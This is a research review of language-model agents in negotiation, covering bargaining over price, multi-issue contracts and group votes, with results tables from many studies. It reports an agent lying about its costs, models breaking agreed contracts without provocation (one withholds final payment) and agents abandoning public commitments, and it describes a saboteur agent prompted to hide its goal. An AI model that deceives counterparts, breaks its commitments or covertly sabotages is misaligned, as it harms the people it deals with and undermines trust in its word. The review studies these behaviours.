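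The supply contract from the earlier example of wasteful terms shows how this can work. Each unit costs 30 to make and sells for 60, and an even split of the profit from the best order, 80 units, gives each side about 1,080. If the supplier's agent believes the cost is 45, and the two sides choose the order and even split that would be best at that cost, they order about 73 units and the retailer makes about 505. The supplier would also make about 505 at the believed cost of 45, but its real cost is 15 lower per unit, so it actually makes about 1,600.

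In this example, the lie costs the retailer more than half its profit but reduces total profit by less than 3%, so it mostly affects how the profit is split. Total profit would fall much more if the false cost made the supplier's agent refuse contracts that were worth signing.

### One house, one zone of agreement

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and models haggle over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer's limit is always $235,000 and the seller's is $225,000. The human results come from a 2023 dataset by Heddaya and colleagues. Shah and colleagues ran 100 negotiations with each of four small OpenAI models, using the same model as buyer and seller.

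| Bargainers | Median price | Buyer's share of the surplus at that price | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | 5.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 65% | 6.2 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 87% | 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 100% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 100% | 5.3 |

All of these prices produce the same total gain of $10,000, so the comparison is about bargaining style and how the gain is split, not efficiency. The median prices were almost the same when the bargainers could exchange only numbers.

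Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers to describe how it conceded. From this curve they calculated a rigidity index, the fraction of the negotiation outside the period of fastest concession. Human buyers scored 0.64, so they made most of their concessions in about two of their 5.6 turns. Buyers using GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008, so they conceded steadily throughout. All the model buyers scored lower than human buyers, between 0.008 and 0.39. Seller scores were closer, at 0.72 for people and 0.56 to 0.74 for the models.

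These figures are uncertain because each curve has four adjustable parameters and a typical negotiation had only five or six turns to fit. Shah and colleagues describe the index as the share of turns in which a bargainer repeats an offer or refuses to concede, but their formula measures something slightly different.

The model buyers conceded steadily but still got a better price than human buyers. The weakness was among the sellers. Those using three of the four models often revealed the lowest price they would accept early on, although they were instructed not to.

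The fixed limits make it hard to tell how well the buyers were bargaining. As buyers, all four models typically opened at $225,000. This is exactly the seller's hidden limit, but it is also a round number $10,000 below the buyer's own limit. If the seller's limit had been $228,000, the same opening bid might have led to a higher price or a failed negotiation, but an experiment that always uses the same two limits can't show which.

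Shah and colleagues also varied each side's time pressure and alternatives. When the buyer had the stronger position and the prompt included details about the house, o4-mini's median price rose to $235,000, the worst possible for the buyer. Without those details, the median was $225,000. They conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but four small models from one company are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

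### People bargaining with a model

In the newest comparison, *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 participants at the University of Osaka bargained over how to divide 100 points with either another person or GPT-5.4. Both sides knew the total, so the experiment doesn't test hidden valuations, but it does show how often bargaining fails without them.

The players had up to three chances to agree. The first player made the first and third offers, and the second player made the second. Each delay reduced the first player's share to 60% of its value and the second player's share to 40%.

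| Pairing | Agreed at once | Agreed after one rejection | Agreed after two rejections | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 88.5% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 8.5% |
| Person and GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 9.2% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Person and GPT-5.4, with its earnings possibly going to another participant | 90.8% | 8.1% | 1.2% | 0% |

Pairs that included GPT-5.4 rarely ended without a deal, but this saved less value than a reader might expect from the last column. Two people kept about 89% of the available points, while a person and GPT-5.4 kept between 90% and 92%, calculated from the discounts. The gain was small because more of the deals with GPT-5.4 came late. There were also few failures, 11 out of 130 between people and 5 out of 260 with GPT-5.4, and Fu and colleagues don't analyse them separately.

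GPT-5.4 rejected about 15% of people's opening offers in the ordinary version, and each time it then proposed a deal worth less to itself than the offer it had rejected. It kept an average of 42 points for itself in these counteroffers, which the delay reduced to 16.8. If it rejected an offer of 30 points and made that average counteroffer, it would be asking for a deal worth about 13 points less. People also proposed deals worth less to themselves after 11 of their 15 rejections of other people's offers and all 18 of their rejections of GPT-5.4's offers.

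Chen and Huang (2026) had human retailers negotiate wholesale prices and quantities with model suppliers. According to Fu and colleagues, the results mostly resembled those between people, but the models obtained higher wholesale prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. Liang and Xu add that the model suppliers needed a minimum acceptable profit in their instructions to behave stably. Some of their human-like performance therefore came from the experimenters' guidance.

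### How far the comparisons carry over

The closest comparisons between people and models use old or small models. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and newer models probably lack some of their weaknesses. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest tier never did. Gemini 1.5 Pro's losing chip trades are therefore weak evidence of what a leading model would do now.

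In the chip game, people drafting a proposal also saw what their chips would be worth if someone accepted it. The models had to calculate this themselves, although their prompt showed the gain or loss when they responded to an offer. Some of the models' poor proposals may therefore reflect weak arithmetic rather than generosity.

Experimenters pay people so that they will try to earn more, whereas the prompt told the chip-trading models to make as much money as possible. This difference matters less than the fact that a model's effective goals depend on its prompt and training. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the patience levels written into the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the design could explain. Any comparison with people therefore holds only for the particular prompt the model was given.

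The human groups also differ, and neither represents professional buyers well. Qian and colleagues' participants were anonymous strangers who played two games in a half-hour session that included waiting for others to join. Fu and colleagues' participants were university students, most of whom used ChatGPT regularly.

Repeated runs of one model also vary much less than different people do. When GPT-5.4 moved first, it offered exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. Many runs give a precise estimate of how one model behaves with one prompt, but little evidence of how other models would behave.

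Results from all-model groups may not hold when a model faces a person, because people behave differently towards models than towards other people. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, people offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. They proposed an equal split 27 out of 130 times to people and 9 out of 130 times to the model.

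## Two-party deals over several issues

When a negotiation covers several issues, two parties can agree to a deal even though a different one would have been better for both. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first agent values each unit of A at 2 points and each unit of B at 1, and the second agent's values are the reverse. If they split both goods evenly, each gets 150 points, but each would get 200 if the first took all of A and the second took all of B.

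Agents who know only their own values can't tell that the second deal is better, and they have a reason to hide what they want most. If the first agent admits that it mainly wants A, the second can pretend to want A just as much and, starting from the even split, demand the rest of B in return for 25 units of A. The first agent would then hold 75 units of A, worth the same 150 points as before, while the second would have 225 points. If both hide their preferences to avoid being exploited, they may settle for the even split without learning that it is wasteful.

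The exploitative deal is unfair, but it is on the Pareto frontier because no other division would help one agent without hurting the other. A deal that gives the second agent everything is also on the frontier, even though it totals 300 points, the same as the wasteful even split. When the parties can't pay each other, a low joint total may therefore come from an uneven division rather than from waste.

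Albayaydh and Zhao gave this example, and variants with other values, to two small Llama models from Meta. The deals the models reached in free conversation averaged 75% and 76% of the maximum. In the basic example, dividing the goods at random would also average 75%, so the models seem to have made little use of the differences in what each side valued. A formal message format raised the larger model's average to about 83% but barely changed the smaller one's.

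### Private projects and a shared pool

Yao and colleagues designed a more complex version of the same problem, a resource-sharing game in which two agents buy from a pool of 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold, or the equivalent under other names. Each agent has a limited budget, may buy at most two kinds of resource, and has three private projects that turn particular combinations of resources into points. Each can send up to five non-binding messages before submitting its purchases. If their combined demand for any resource exceeds the supply (an "overdraw"), both get nothing for that round. Each game lasts four rounds.

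Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games in all six pairings. The researchers measured conflict by dividing the highest possible joint reward by the sum of what each agent could earn if it had the whole pool. The ratio is 1 when both agents can have everything they want, and 0.5 when their combined reward can reach only half of that sum. Every model could solve these puzzles alone with full information.

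The researchers also ran 72 games without conversation, in which each model played only against itself. The table compares these with the self-play games that allowed conversation.

| Conflict (ratio) | Joint efficiency, no talk | Joint efficiency, talk | Overdraws, no talk | Overdraws, talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (1.0) | 56.8% | 87.2% | 38.5% | 8.8% |
| Moderate (0.8) | 29.0% | 75.3% | 67.0% | 18.8% |
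| High (0.5) | 18.0% | 63.2% | 78.2% | 30.5% |

Talking helped a great deal, mostly by preventing overdraws. Overdraws still caused most of the loss among pairs that talked. At high conflict, these pairs lost 36.8% of the best joint reward, and 30.5 percentage points of that came from overdrawn rounds, in which both got nothing. In the other rounds they realised about 91% of the best joint reward, so they lost much less to poor terms than to failed coordination.

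In one exchange, the agents reached a sensible agreement but still overdrew the supply. The first agent's project earned 9 points from 5 wood and 1 stone, and the second's earned 9 from 1 wood and 5 stone. The first proposed taking 8 wood and 2 stone and leaving 2 wood and 8 stone for the other, who accepted. When it was time to buy, the first agent worked out its purchase from scratch, found that 10 wood would let it run its project twice, and requested all 10. Together they requested 12 wood when only 10 was available, so both scored zero.

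The agreement they abandoned would have given them 9 points each. The highest joint total in this puzzle is 19, but to reach it one agent must accept 7 points or fewer. Each agent was prompted to maximise its own reward, so refusing the 7-point share would have been reasonable. The even split was also on the Pareto frontier, but its total of 18 would have counted as a shortfall from the joint optimum, so some of the shortfall measured at high conflict isn't waste.

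Agents could have made lopsided outcomes acceptable by taking turns getting the higher score over the four rounds, but they rarely did. When the projects stayed the same, the higher score switched from one agent to the other between consecutive rounds only 16.3% of the time.

### Mixed pairs and four kinds of failure

Two different models often did better than two copies of the same one. The table gives joint efficiency for each pairing, along with overdraws at high conflict.

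| Pair | No conflict | Moderate | High | Overdraws at high conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, self-play | 94.0% | 85.6% | 68.2% | 22.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5, self-play | 91.1% | 79.4% | 63.7% | 30.0% |
| Qwen 3.5, self-play | 76.1% | 61.2% | 56.8% | 38.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 97.9% | 89.7% | 79.8% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 | 87.4% | 77.4% | 74.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 85.1% | 74.1% | 63.8% | 29.4% |

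Yao and colleagues suggest that when goals conflict, it helps if the agents have different habits. At high conflict, the Sonnet and GPT-5 mini pair did better because it avoided overdraws. In rounds without an overdraw, the pair realised about 89% of the best joint reward, about the same as either model in self-play. It also reached the joint optimum slightly less often than GPT-5 mini did with itself. Two copies of a model may be more likely to claim the same resource at the same time. If so, self-play overestimates how often agents from different companies would do this.

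The researchers identify four kinds of failure, the first of which is a lack of shared history. In half the games, they wiped one agent's memory after every round. This lowered the share of rounds that reached the joint optimum by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, but Sonnet did slightly better. Sonnet tended to use all its messages, which may have made up for the lost history.

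Memory also had a drawback, because it made agents more likely to stick to earlier plans. After a round that went reasonably well but could have gone better, pairs repeated exactly the same purchases 29.2% of the time. The rate was 40.7% when both agents remembered earlier rounds and 15.9% when one didn't.

Agents also sometimes settled for equal amounts when an unequal split would have produced more. In one game, an agent explained that 6 stone would let it run a project twice for 18 points, then agreed that each side would take 5. This failure is easy to recognise in transcripts but was fairly rare. Agents asked for equal amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and about half of those rounds fell short of the optimum.

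Broken agreements did more damage. According to a language model's labels of the transcripts, an agent abandoned a public commitment in 17.1% of all rounds and 41.7% of rounds with an overdraw. Yao and colleagues attribute this to models losing track of what they had agreed. That fits the wood example, where the agent's private reasoning never mentioned the deal. In other cases an agent dropped a plan after spotting a better option for itself. This could be deliberate, since the game doesn't penalize broken promises. The researchers leave separating confusion from deliberate betrayal to later work.

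### What happens when nothing is hidden

Yao and colleagues tested whether hidden information was the main cause of these losses by running 120 games between GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 with both project lists in each agent's prompt. If it was, most of the losses should disappear.

| Measure | Projects private | Projects shown |
|---|---|---|
| Joint efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Overdraws | 12.3% | 8.1% |
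| Rounds at the joint optimum | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Wasteful equal splits | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Improvable plans repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Abandoned commitments | 14.8% | 13.8% |

Transparency reduced the pair's loss of 20.4 percentage points by 5.7 points, or about 28%. It nearly eliminated wasteful equal splits, presumably because both agents could see what they lost by splitting equally. But agents broke commitments about as often as before and stuck to mediocre plans twice as often. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is making and carrying out a joint plan.

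The benefit varied with the setting. At high conflict, when both agents remembered earlier rounds, efficiency rose from 78.1% to 89.0%, which halved the loss. When one agent's memory disappeared after each round, efficiency rose only from 70.0% to 73.5%.

The 28% figure is a rough estimate of the effect of hidden information and could be too high or too low. In the original game, both agents' projects had the same names, "project_a" to "project_c". In one transcript, each agent thought the other's description of "project_c" was a misreading of the rules, and they argued about which was correct. The labelling model found incompatible beliefs of some kind in 37.5% of this pair's rounds when projects were private and in 1.0% when they weren't. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from clearing up confusion about labels, which has little to do with hidden preferences.

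However, the treatment may have left out information the agents needed. In 12 further games that also disclosed each agent's reward function, the pair reached the joint optimum in 64.6% of rounds. Yao and colleagues infer that agents need to know what the other side stands to gain as well as which resources it needs, but 12 games are too few to settle this.

Results for one pair may not carry over to others either. The paper describes GPT-5 mini and Qwen as the weakest mixed pair at high conflict, but its results show that Qwen and Sonnet did worse, at 63.8% against 74.0%. Qwen and Sonnet improved with a much milder change. When the prompt told both agents to begin by sharing their projects, overdraws fell from 28.7% to 17.5% and the share of rounds at the joint optimum rose from 20.7% to 28.8%. Asking them to reason about the other side's goals instead lowered that share to 16.3%. Each test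 had only 20 games.

### Bargaining over price and terms together

Waste is easier to measure when the parties can also pay each other. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 simulated negotiations over online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. A contract sets a price and several other terms, such as the length of a lease or the return policy. Each agent knows its own price limit and what every term is worth to it in money, but not the other side's figures.

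As in Liang and Xu's supply contract, the payment cancels out of the two sides' combined gains. A contract therefore maximizes the joint surplus by setting each of the other terms where its combined value is highest. Suppose a lease can run from 6 to 12 months, and each extra month is worth 30 dollars to the landlord but costs the tenant 10. Each extra month adds 20 dollars to the joint surplus, so the best lease lasts 12 months, with a lower rent to compensate the tenant. A six-month lease yields 120 dollars less at any rent. In a two-party negotiation, every contract on the frontier reaches the maximum joint surplus.

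An agreement requires both agents to submit identical contracts within 20 rounds. The table shows how often each model failed to agree and what share of the maximum surplus it realised over all tasks. Each model played both buyers and sellers. Failed negotiations count as zero surplus, as do contracts that leave either party worse off than no deal.

| Model | No agreement in time | Share of maximum surplus realised |
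|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 41% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.7% | 35% |
| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 29% |

The models nearly always agreed, but rarely on the best terms. Their agreements captured on average between 57% (InternVL3) and 67% (Gemini) of the maximum surplus. Claude came within 5% of the maximum most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4.

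Missed deals explain little of the gap between those averages and the much lower shares in the table. Most of it must come from signed contracts that scored zero because they harmed one side. By this calculation, roughly a fifth of Gemini's agreements and more than two-fifths of InternVL3's were false agreements, possibly because the prompt gives each agent a price limit that does not depend on the other terms. A buyer who stays below the limit can still lose money by accepting slow delivery or a poor return policy.

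Negotiations ended after 3.2 to 6.6 rounds on average, usually long before the deadline, so lack of time doesn't explain why the agents missed better contracts that were still available. When Liu, Gu and colleagues had Qwen simulate its opponent before choosing an offer, its score rose by only 1.4 points out of 100 on a sample of 32 tasks.

Only 40 of the 160 tasks behind these results have one buyer and one seller, and the rest add competing buyers, competing sellers or both. Gemini realised 58% of the maximum surplus in the two-party tasks and 52% in the others, so for this model competition explains only a small part of the loss. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, since agents can gain by misstating how much a term matters to them, just as they can by misstating a price limit. AgenticPay's results don't show how much is unavoidable, because it has no version in which agents can see each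 other's preferences.

### Contracts in ordinary language

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had two agents, a customer and a caterer, write their own contract terms, as people do in real contracts, rather than choose from a fixed menu. The agents had to settle the price of each dish and the dates of deliveries and payments over 11 weeks, and could add any other clauses. The caterer's ingredients might change in price, spoil or fail to arrive. Nobody told the agents what a contract would be worth, so they had to estimate its value from what might happen in those weeks.

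The negotiators were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, all with extended reasoning. They had up to 50 rounds to negotiate. Gemini 3.6 Flash also translated each finished contract into formal terms, which the researchers used to calculate each party's expected gain if both kept to the deal.

The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15.1% of the contracts left a party worse off than no deal. These losses depended heavily on uncertainty. In four of the six versions of the task, all nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. Only three pairings did so in one of the two versions with the most uncertainty, and seven in the other.

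Models almost never made this mistake when they haggled over price in Bergemann and colleagues' study, where each was given its exact limit. People, too, made far more bad trades when they had to estimate an asset's value. The assumption that negotiators know their own valuations is stronger than it may seem when a deal has many parts.

The contracts also left out clauses for when things go wrong, such as permission to replace a missing dish with another of equal value. Sajja and Zimmermann calculate that contracts with such clauses could have given the parties more without being harder to fulfil. But when they told the models to include these clauses, the models did so and the contracts became hardly any more reliable, which suggests that the models have more trouble choosing useful clauses than remembering to include them.

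A simple bargaining program did better than the models. It does not reveal its private information, starts with a demanding target and lowers that target as the deadline approaches. Even under high uncertainty it found contracts that benefited both sides, so hidden information did not make such contracts impossible. The comparison favours the program, because the researchers compare its best results from runs with many different settings to the models' averages over three negotiations.

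A separate test used ready-made contracts to measure whether the models would honour them when facing a program that kept its side of the deal. Depending on the model and role, the models broke the contract without provocation in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol was the worst offender as a customer, typically withholding the final payment after the food had arrived. That shifts money from the caterer to the customer without destroying value, whereas a caterer who stops delivering may destroy some. Telling the models not to break the contract first, or that the parties would deal with each other again, reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

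### When most negotiations fail

Strong models with plenty of time nearly always agree on something, but Lee (2026) found that small models under tighter conditions can fail most of the time. The study, *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays*, examined whether agents could save money by negotiating in shorthand. A buyer and a supplier had to agree on the number of seats, unit price, contract length, support level and start date. These terms allow 1,440 contracts, and Lee checked which ones both sides could accept.

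The models were GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.7 Flash, all with reasoning switched off. When they negotiated in English and a good deal existed, they declared an impasse in 102 of 241 dialogues, or 42%.

The full failure rate is higher than 42% because that figure leaves out dialogues that ran out of turns. Only 80 of all 360 English dialogues, including those where no deal was possible, ended correctly. Even if all 80 ended in deals, the agents missed at least 161 of the 241 good deals, or 67%. GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached one agreement in 118 dialogues and missed at least 76 of the 77 good deals available to them.

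A longer turn limit might have let some of these negotiations reach agreement. When GPT-5.4 nano negotiated with Gemini, 44% of English dialogues hit the limit, and two copies of GPT-5.4 nano ran out of turns more often than they gave up. Claude Haiku and Qwen mostly declared an impasse, which more time alone wouldn't have prevented. Lee doesn't separate the effects of poor searching from those of lack of time.

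The instructions may have contributed too. Every message ended with a reminder of the exact words for accepting an offer or declaring an impasse, because models negotiating in English otherwise forgot them. This made valid endings more likely, but it also meant the agents repeatedly read that they could give up. Agreeing on a shorthand first didn't help much. GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini agreed on a shorthand in 121 of 135 dialogues but on a contract in only 9.

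Sajja and Zimmermann's models were stronger, but they also used extended reasoning, had up to 50 rounds and faced a different task, so the contrast with their 98% agreement rate can't be attributed to model strength alone. An experiment would have to change one of these factors at a time to show which matters most.

Recording errors can also inflate a failure rate. Albayaydh and Zhao used a program to detect agreements in free conversation, and an early version found that the smaller Llama model succeeded in 70% of negotiations. After they corrected the program and ran 30 new negotiations, the model succeeded in 90%. They then read the three remaining failures and found that two were agreements the program had missed. In one, the agents had clearly agreed on a division but never used the required word "ACCEPT". In the other, they used the word but put it on the same line as the division,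 where the program didn't recognise it. The third was a real failure, in which an agent made a counter-offer and accepted it in the same message. With the two missed agreements counted, the failure rate was about 3% instead of 10%.

Scores that combine several goals can also mislead. In AgenticPay's main score, up to 80 of the 100 points depend on the product of the two sides' gains, which favours even splits. If the agents sign in the first round, a contract that realises the entire surplus but divides it 90 to 10 scores about 49, while one that wastes 30% of the surplus and divides the rest evenly scores about 59. Gemini's best overall score of 42.3 therefore can't show how much value the agents wasted, because uneven splits also lower the score.

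## Negotiations that need the consent of a group

In a group negotiation, a proposal has to meet several members' private thresholds at once, and changing it to satisfy one member can lose the support of another. The voting rule determines how many members must agree, so it affects how many good deals a group misses and how many bad ones it accepts.

Suppose three towns are choosing a site for a shared swimming pool. Each town knows only its own scores for the possible sites and for having no pool.

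| Site | Ashby | Barton | Colby | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 40 | 45 | 50 | 135 |
| North | 75 | 60 | 35 | 170 |
| South | 70 | 35 | 75 | 180 |
| Central | 50 | 50 | 55 | 155 |

Ashby proposes the northern site, its favourite, which would leave Colby 15 points worse off than no deal. If Ashby switches to the southern site to gain Colby's vote, Barton loses 10 points. Under majority rule either site can pass, but the result would be a false agreement. If all three must agree, only the central site can pass. But after two refusals, Ashby can't tell whether any site would suit everyone.

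Vetoes protect each town but can reduce the total. The central site gives the towns 20 more points in total than no deal, and the southern site gives them 45 more. Payments between the towns could prevent this loss. If the points were money and Ashby paid Barton 15, the southern site would give the towns 55, 50 and 75, which is at least as good for each of them as the central site.

Acceptable deals also quickly become scarce as the group grows. If each party would independently accept a random half of all deals, two parties would both accept 25% of them, three parties 12.5% and six parties 1.6%. If a deal can pass with one of the six dissenting, the share rises to 10.9%, or to 7.8% if two of the six hold vetoes. The incentive to bluff is a separate problem, and Mailath and Postlewaite proved that it can make unanimous consent less and less likely as groups grow.

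### The six-party game

Much of the research on groups of language models builds on a game in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), adapted from a classroom exercise. A company wants to build a coastal sports complex and negotiates with a funding ministry, an environmental group, a union, neighbouring cities and a governor. They must settle five issues, such as the size of the government grant, with 720 possible combinations. Each party has secret scores for every option and a secret minimum total score for accepting a deal.

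The parties take 24 turns to discuss and propose deals, and then the company makes a final proposal. That proposal succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the company and the ministry. In the standard version, every party is told in the prompt that any deal above its minimum is better than none.

With the best prompt, GPT-4 reached a valid final deal in 81% of games and satisfied all six parties in 33%, compared with 20% and 8% for GPT-3.5. When the prompt also told GPT-4 to score earlier deals and draft several candidate deals, the success rate fell to 15%, because the agents favoured deals that were good for themselves.

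Abdelnabi and colleagues also removed some of the players and measured how often everyone who remained was satisfied:

| Players | GPT-4 | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 66% | 35% |
| 4 | 81% | 38% | 20% |
| 5 | 66% | – | 10% |
| 6 | 33% | 17% | 8% |

Removing a player also removes a threshold, which makes more deals acceptable, so the apparently strong effect of group size may partly reflect the number of acceptable deals. When the group stayed at six players but higher thresholds cut the number of valid deals from 55 to 17, by the researchers' count, GPT-4's success rate fell from 81% to 30%. The voting rule matters too. GPT-4 did better with six players and one permitted dissenter (81%) than with five players who all had to agree (66%).

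### What the reproduction found

*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) found that this game barely tests negotiation because the other five parties never vote. A program checks the company's final proposal against their minimum scores, so they can't reject an acceptable deal to seek a better one, and they can influence the outcome only by persuading the company.

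The company hardly needs to hear from the other parties. GPT-4o mini produced a valid deal in 8 of 10 games when all six agents talked, and in 9 of 10 when it played only the company and heard from nobody. The valuations were only partly hidden, because the public description reveals much of what the parties want. For example, it is easy to guess that an environmental group will oppose permanent damage to wildlife.

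García and colleagues also corrected the number of valid deals in the base game from 55 to 77 after finding a bug in the original code. Of those 77 deals, 62 are on the Pareto frontier. The game therefore measures missed deals fairly well but reveals little about how often negotiators agree to deals that leave value unclaimed.

*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, on a version of the game with only 21 valid deals, three of which satisfied all six parties. GPT-4.1 played this version 500 times with each of several methods for estimating what the other parties wanted. The table shows the results when every agent used the same method.

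| Method | Valid final deal | All six satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimates | 76% | 37% |
| Model guesses the others' scores | 69% | 32% |
| Statistical estimate from their offers | 92% | 56% |
| Statistical estimate from offers and conversation | 89% | 62% |

Without explicit estimates, someone proposed a valid deal in 97% of games. In at least 21% of games, then, a valid deal came up but the company's final proposal failed. The company had failed to recognise which deal would pass; holdouts can't explain the failures, because the votes were automatic. Statistical tracking of the others' offers fixed most of the problem. Adding what the parties said helped to satisfy all six, but Konishi and colleagues assume that those statements are broadly truthful.

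### Real votes and no saboteur

Groups can miss good deals even when the proposer has full information. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of GPT-4.1 represent three groups with conflicting interests in 12 games. Each game offered eight plans, and exactly one was a compromise that benefited everyone. One representative chose the final plan after the other two made counteroffers, and then all three voted. Each game ran twice under each voting rule.

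| Voting rule | Plans passed (out of 24) | Passed plans that benefited all three | Passed plans that harmed one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Unanimity | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Majority rule produced only false agreements. When agreement had to be unanimous, 22 of 24 cases ended in an impasse. The vetoes worked as intended, but the proposers almost never put the compromise to a vote.

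A second model, Qwen3-Next-80B, made the same mistake even when another party asked for a plan that would have benefited all three groups. In one of its games, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points if they reached no deal. The second group's representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer, representing the first group, instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second representative vetoed it, so the groups got their no-deal payoffs. Another available plan, worth 57, 47 and 50, would have given the proposer's group more than the requested plan and still left every group better off than no deal.

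In 60 such games under unanimity, the proposer chose a plan that benefited everyone only 6 times, although two of the four plans always did. In another 60 games, where it could also see how many groups each plan would benefit, it chose such a plan 31 times, about as often as it would have by choosing at random. Voters approved all 37 plans that benefited everyone, and the group that stood to lose vetoed the other 83, so every failure came from the proposer's choice of plan.

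The proposers knew the payoffs and knew they needed three votes, but they usually failed to combine the two facts. Ali's results can't show how much worse proposers would do if scores were private. Both models are also well behind the current best.

Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, found an even higher failure rate with five agents negotiating a regulation. The agents had 15 turns to support, oppose, concede, make a counterproposal or leave. An authority would then decide anything unresolved. The agents reached no agreement in 314 of 315 runs without structured notes. Turning on the models' reasoning modes made no difference.

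Agreement was possible, though, since simple programmed negotiators reached it in most runs. When language-model agents kept short private notes on who had conceded what and which issues remained open, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite agreed in 43 of 45 runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 41 of 45. Ready-made notes had no effect, so writing the notes seems to matter.

The 314 failures aren't necessarily missed deals. The agents had ranked goals but no numerical scores, so nobody can calculate whether a particular agreement would have served them better than the authority's decision. They also faced no penalty for waiting. Andric's program recorded an agreement only if it found a pattern of concessions or near-unanimous support at the end, so it would count agents as failing if they converged on similar terms but were still making counterproposals.

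Albayaydh and Zhao tried a three-party division task that had a success rate of 4.2%. They consider the results unusable, so the unsuccessful runs shouldn't count as failed negotiations.

Few human results match these games. Andric cites research on negotiated rulemaking, in which American agencies ask affected parties to agree on a regulation, and reports that roughly a third of proceedings reach full consensus. The stakes and participants are too different for this to be a benchmark, but it makes failure in 99.7% of runs look extreme. Ali cites an experiment in which requiring unanimity could delay agreement among three people. Qian and colleagues gave people and models the same three-player chip-trading game, but each trade needed only one partner's consent.

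### When one party secretly wants no deal

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) combines real votes with private scores and adds a saboteur. Five parties negotiate over five issues with four options each, for 1,024 possible deals. They take turns proposing a complete deal, and the others vote on it at once, with public explanations. A deal passes with four of the five votes, including the proposer's, so it takes two parties to block one. If nothing passes in 15 rounds, each party gets its no-deal payoff.

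One party, the saboteur, secretly gains most from having no deal. It has a plausible public identity and instructions to speak and vote in keeping with it. The other four are honest, and each gets 60 to 70 points out of 100 if there is no deal. In each game, eight to ten deals would leave all four better off than no deal, and they could pass any of these deals without the saboteur's vote.

Two of the honest parties are pragmatic, and the other two are "hard bargainers". Hard bargainers are prompted to reject offers that are only slightly better than no deal unless they have strong evidence that the others won't give more.

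The same parties play 20 different games in a row, and each condition repeats this sequence ten times, for 200 games in total. The table shows the baseline results, with the same model in all five roles. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that the below-threshold figure is a share of all deals, because the percentages match whole numbers of games only under that assumption.

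| Model | Reasoning | Games ending in a deal | Deals someone accepted below their threshold | Games ending in a deal without this error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | On | 41.5% | 0% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 47.0% | 0% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | On | 94.5% | 0.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | On | 95.5% | 14.7% | 81.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Off | 66.5% | 45.9% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Off | 99.5% | 67.8% | 32.0% |

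Turning off reasoning raised the deal rate of both models tested with and without it, but only because they accepted many more deals that were worse for them than walking away. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had the highest deal rate and the lowest rate of deals that avoided this mistake.

### Sabotage or honest impasse?

The baseline in this table leaves out the trust scores that the study was testing, but the saboteur is present in every condition, including the baseline. The failure rates of 53% for Gemini and 58.5% for Grok therefore don't measure how often honest negotiators fail to agree.

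The saboteur wasn't solely responsible either, since it couldn't block a deal alone. Even in the baseline, Gemini's hard bargainers rejected 72% of the offers above their threshold, and Grok's rejected 81%. When agents had trust scores, around 90% of Gemini's failed games and up to 48% of Grok's included a near miss, in which an honest party proposed a deal that was good for all four honest parties, but one hard bargainer and the saboteur voted against it. The deal would have passed if either had voted yes.

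Getting good terms accepted was harder than finding them. In the baseline with Gemini or Grok, when an honest party proposed terms that were good for all four honest parties, the proposal passed only about one time in ten. The instruction to hold out must have caused some of these failures, so the results are weak evidence of how often agents would fail if their owners simply wanted a profitable deal.

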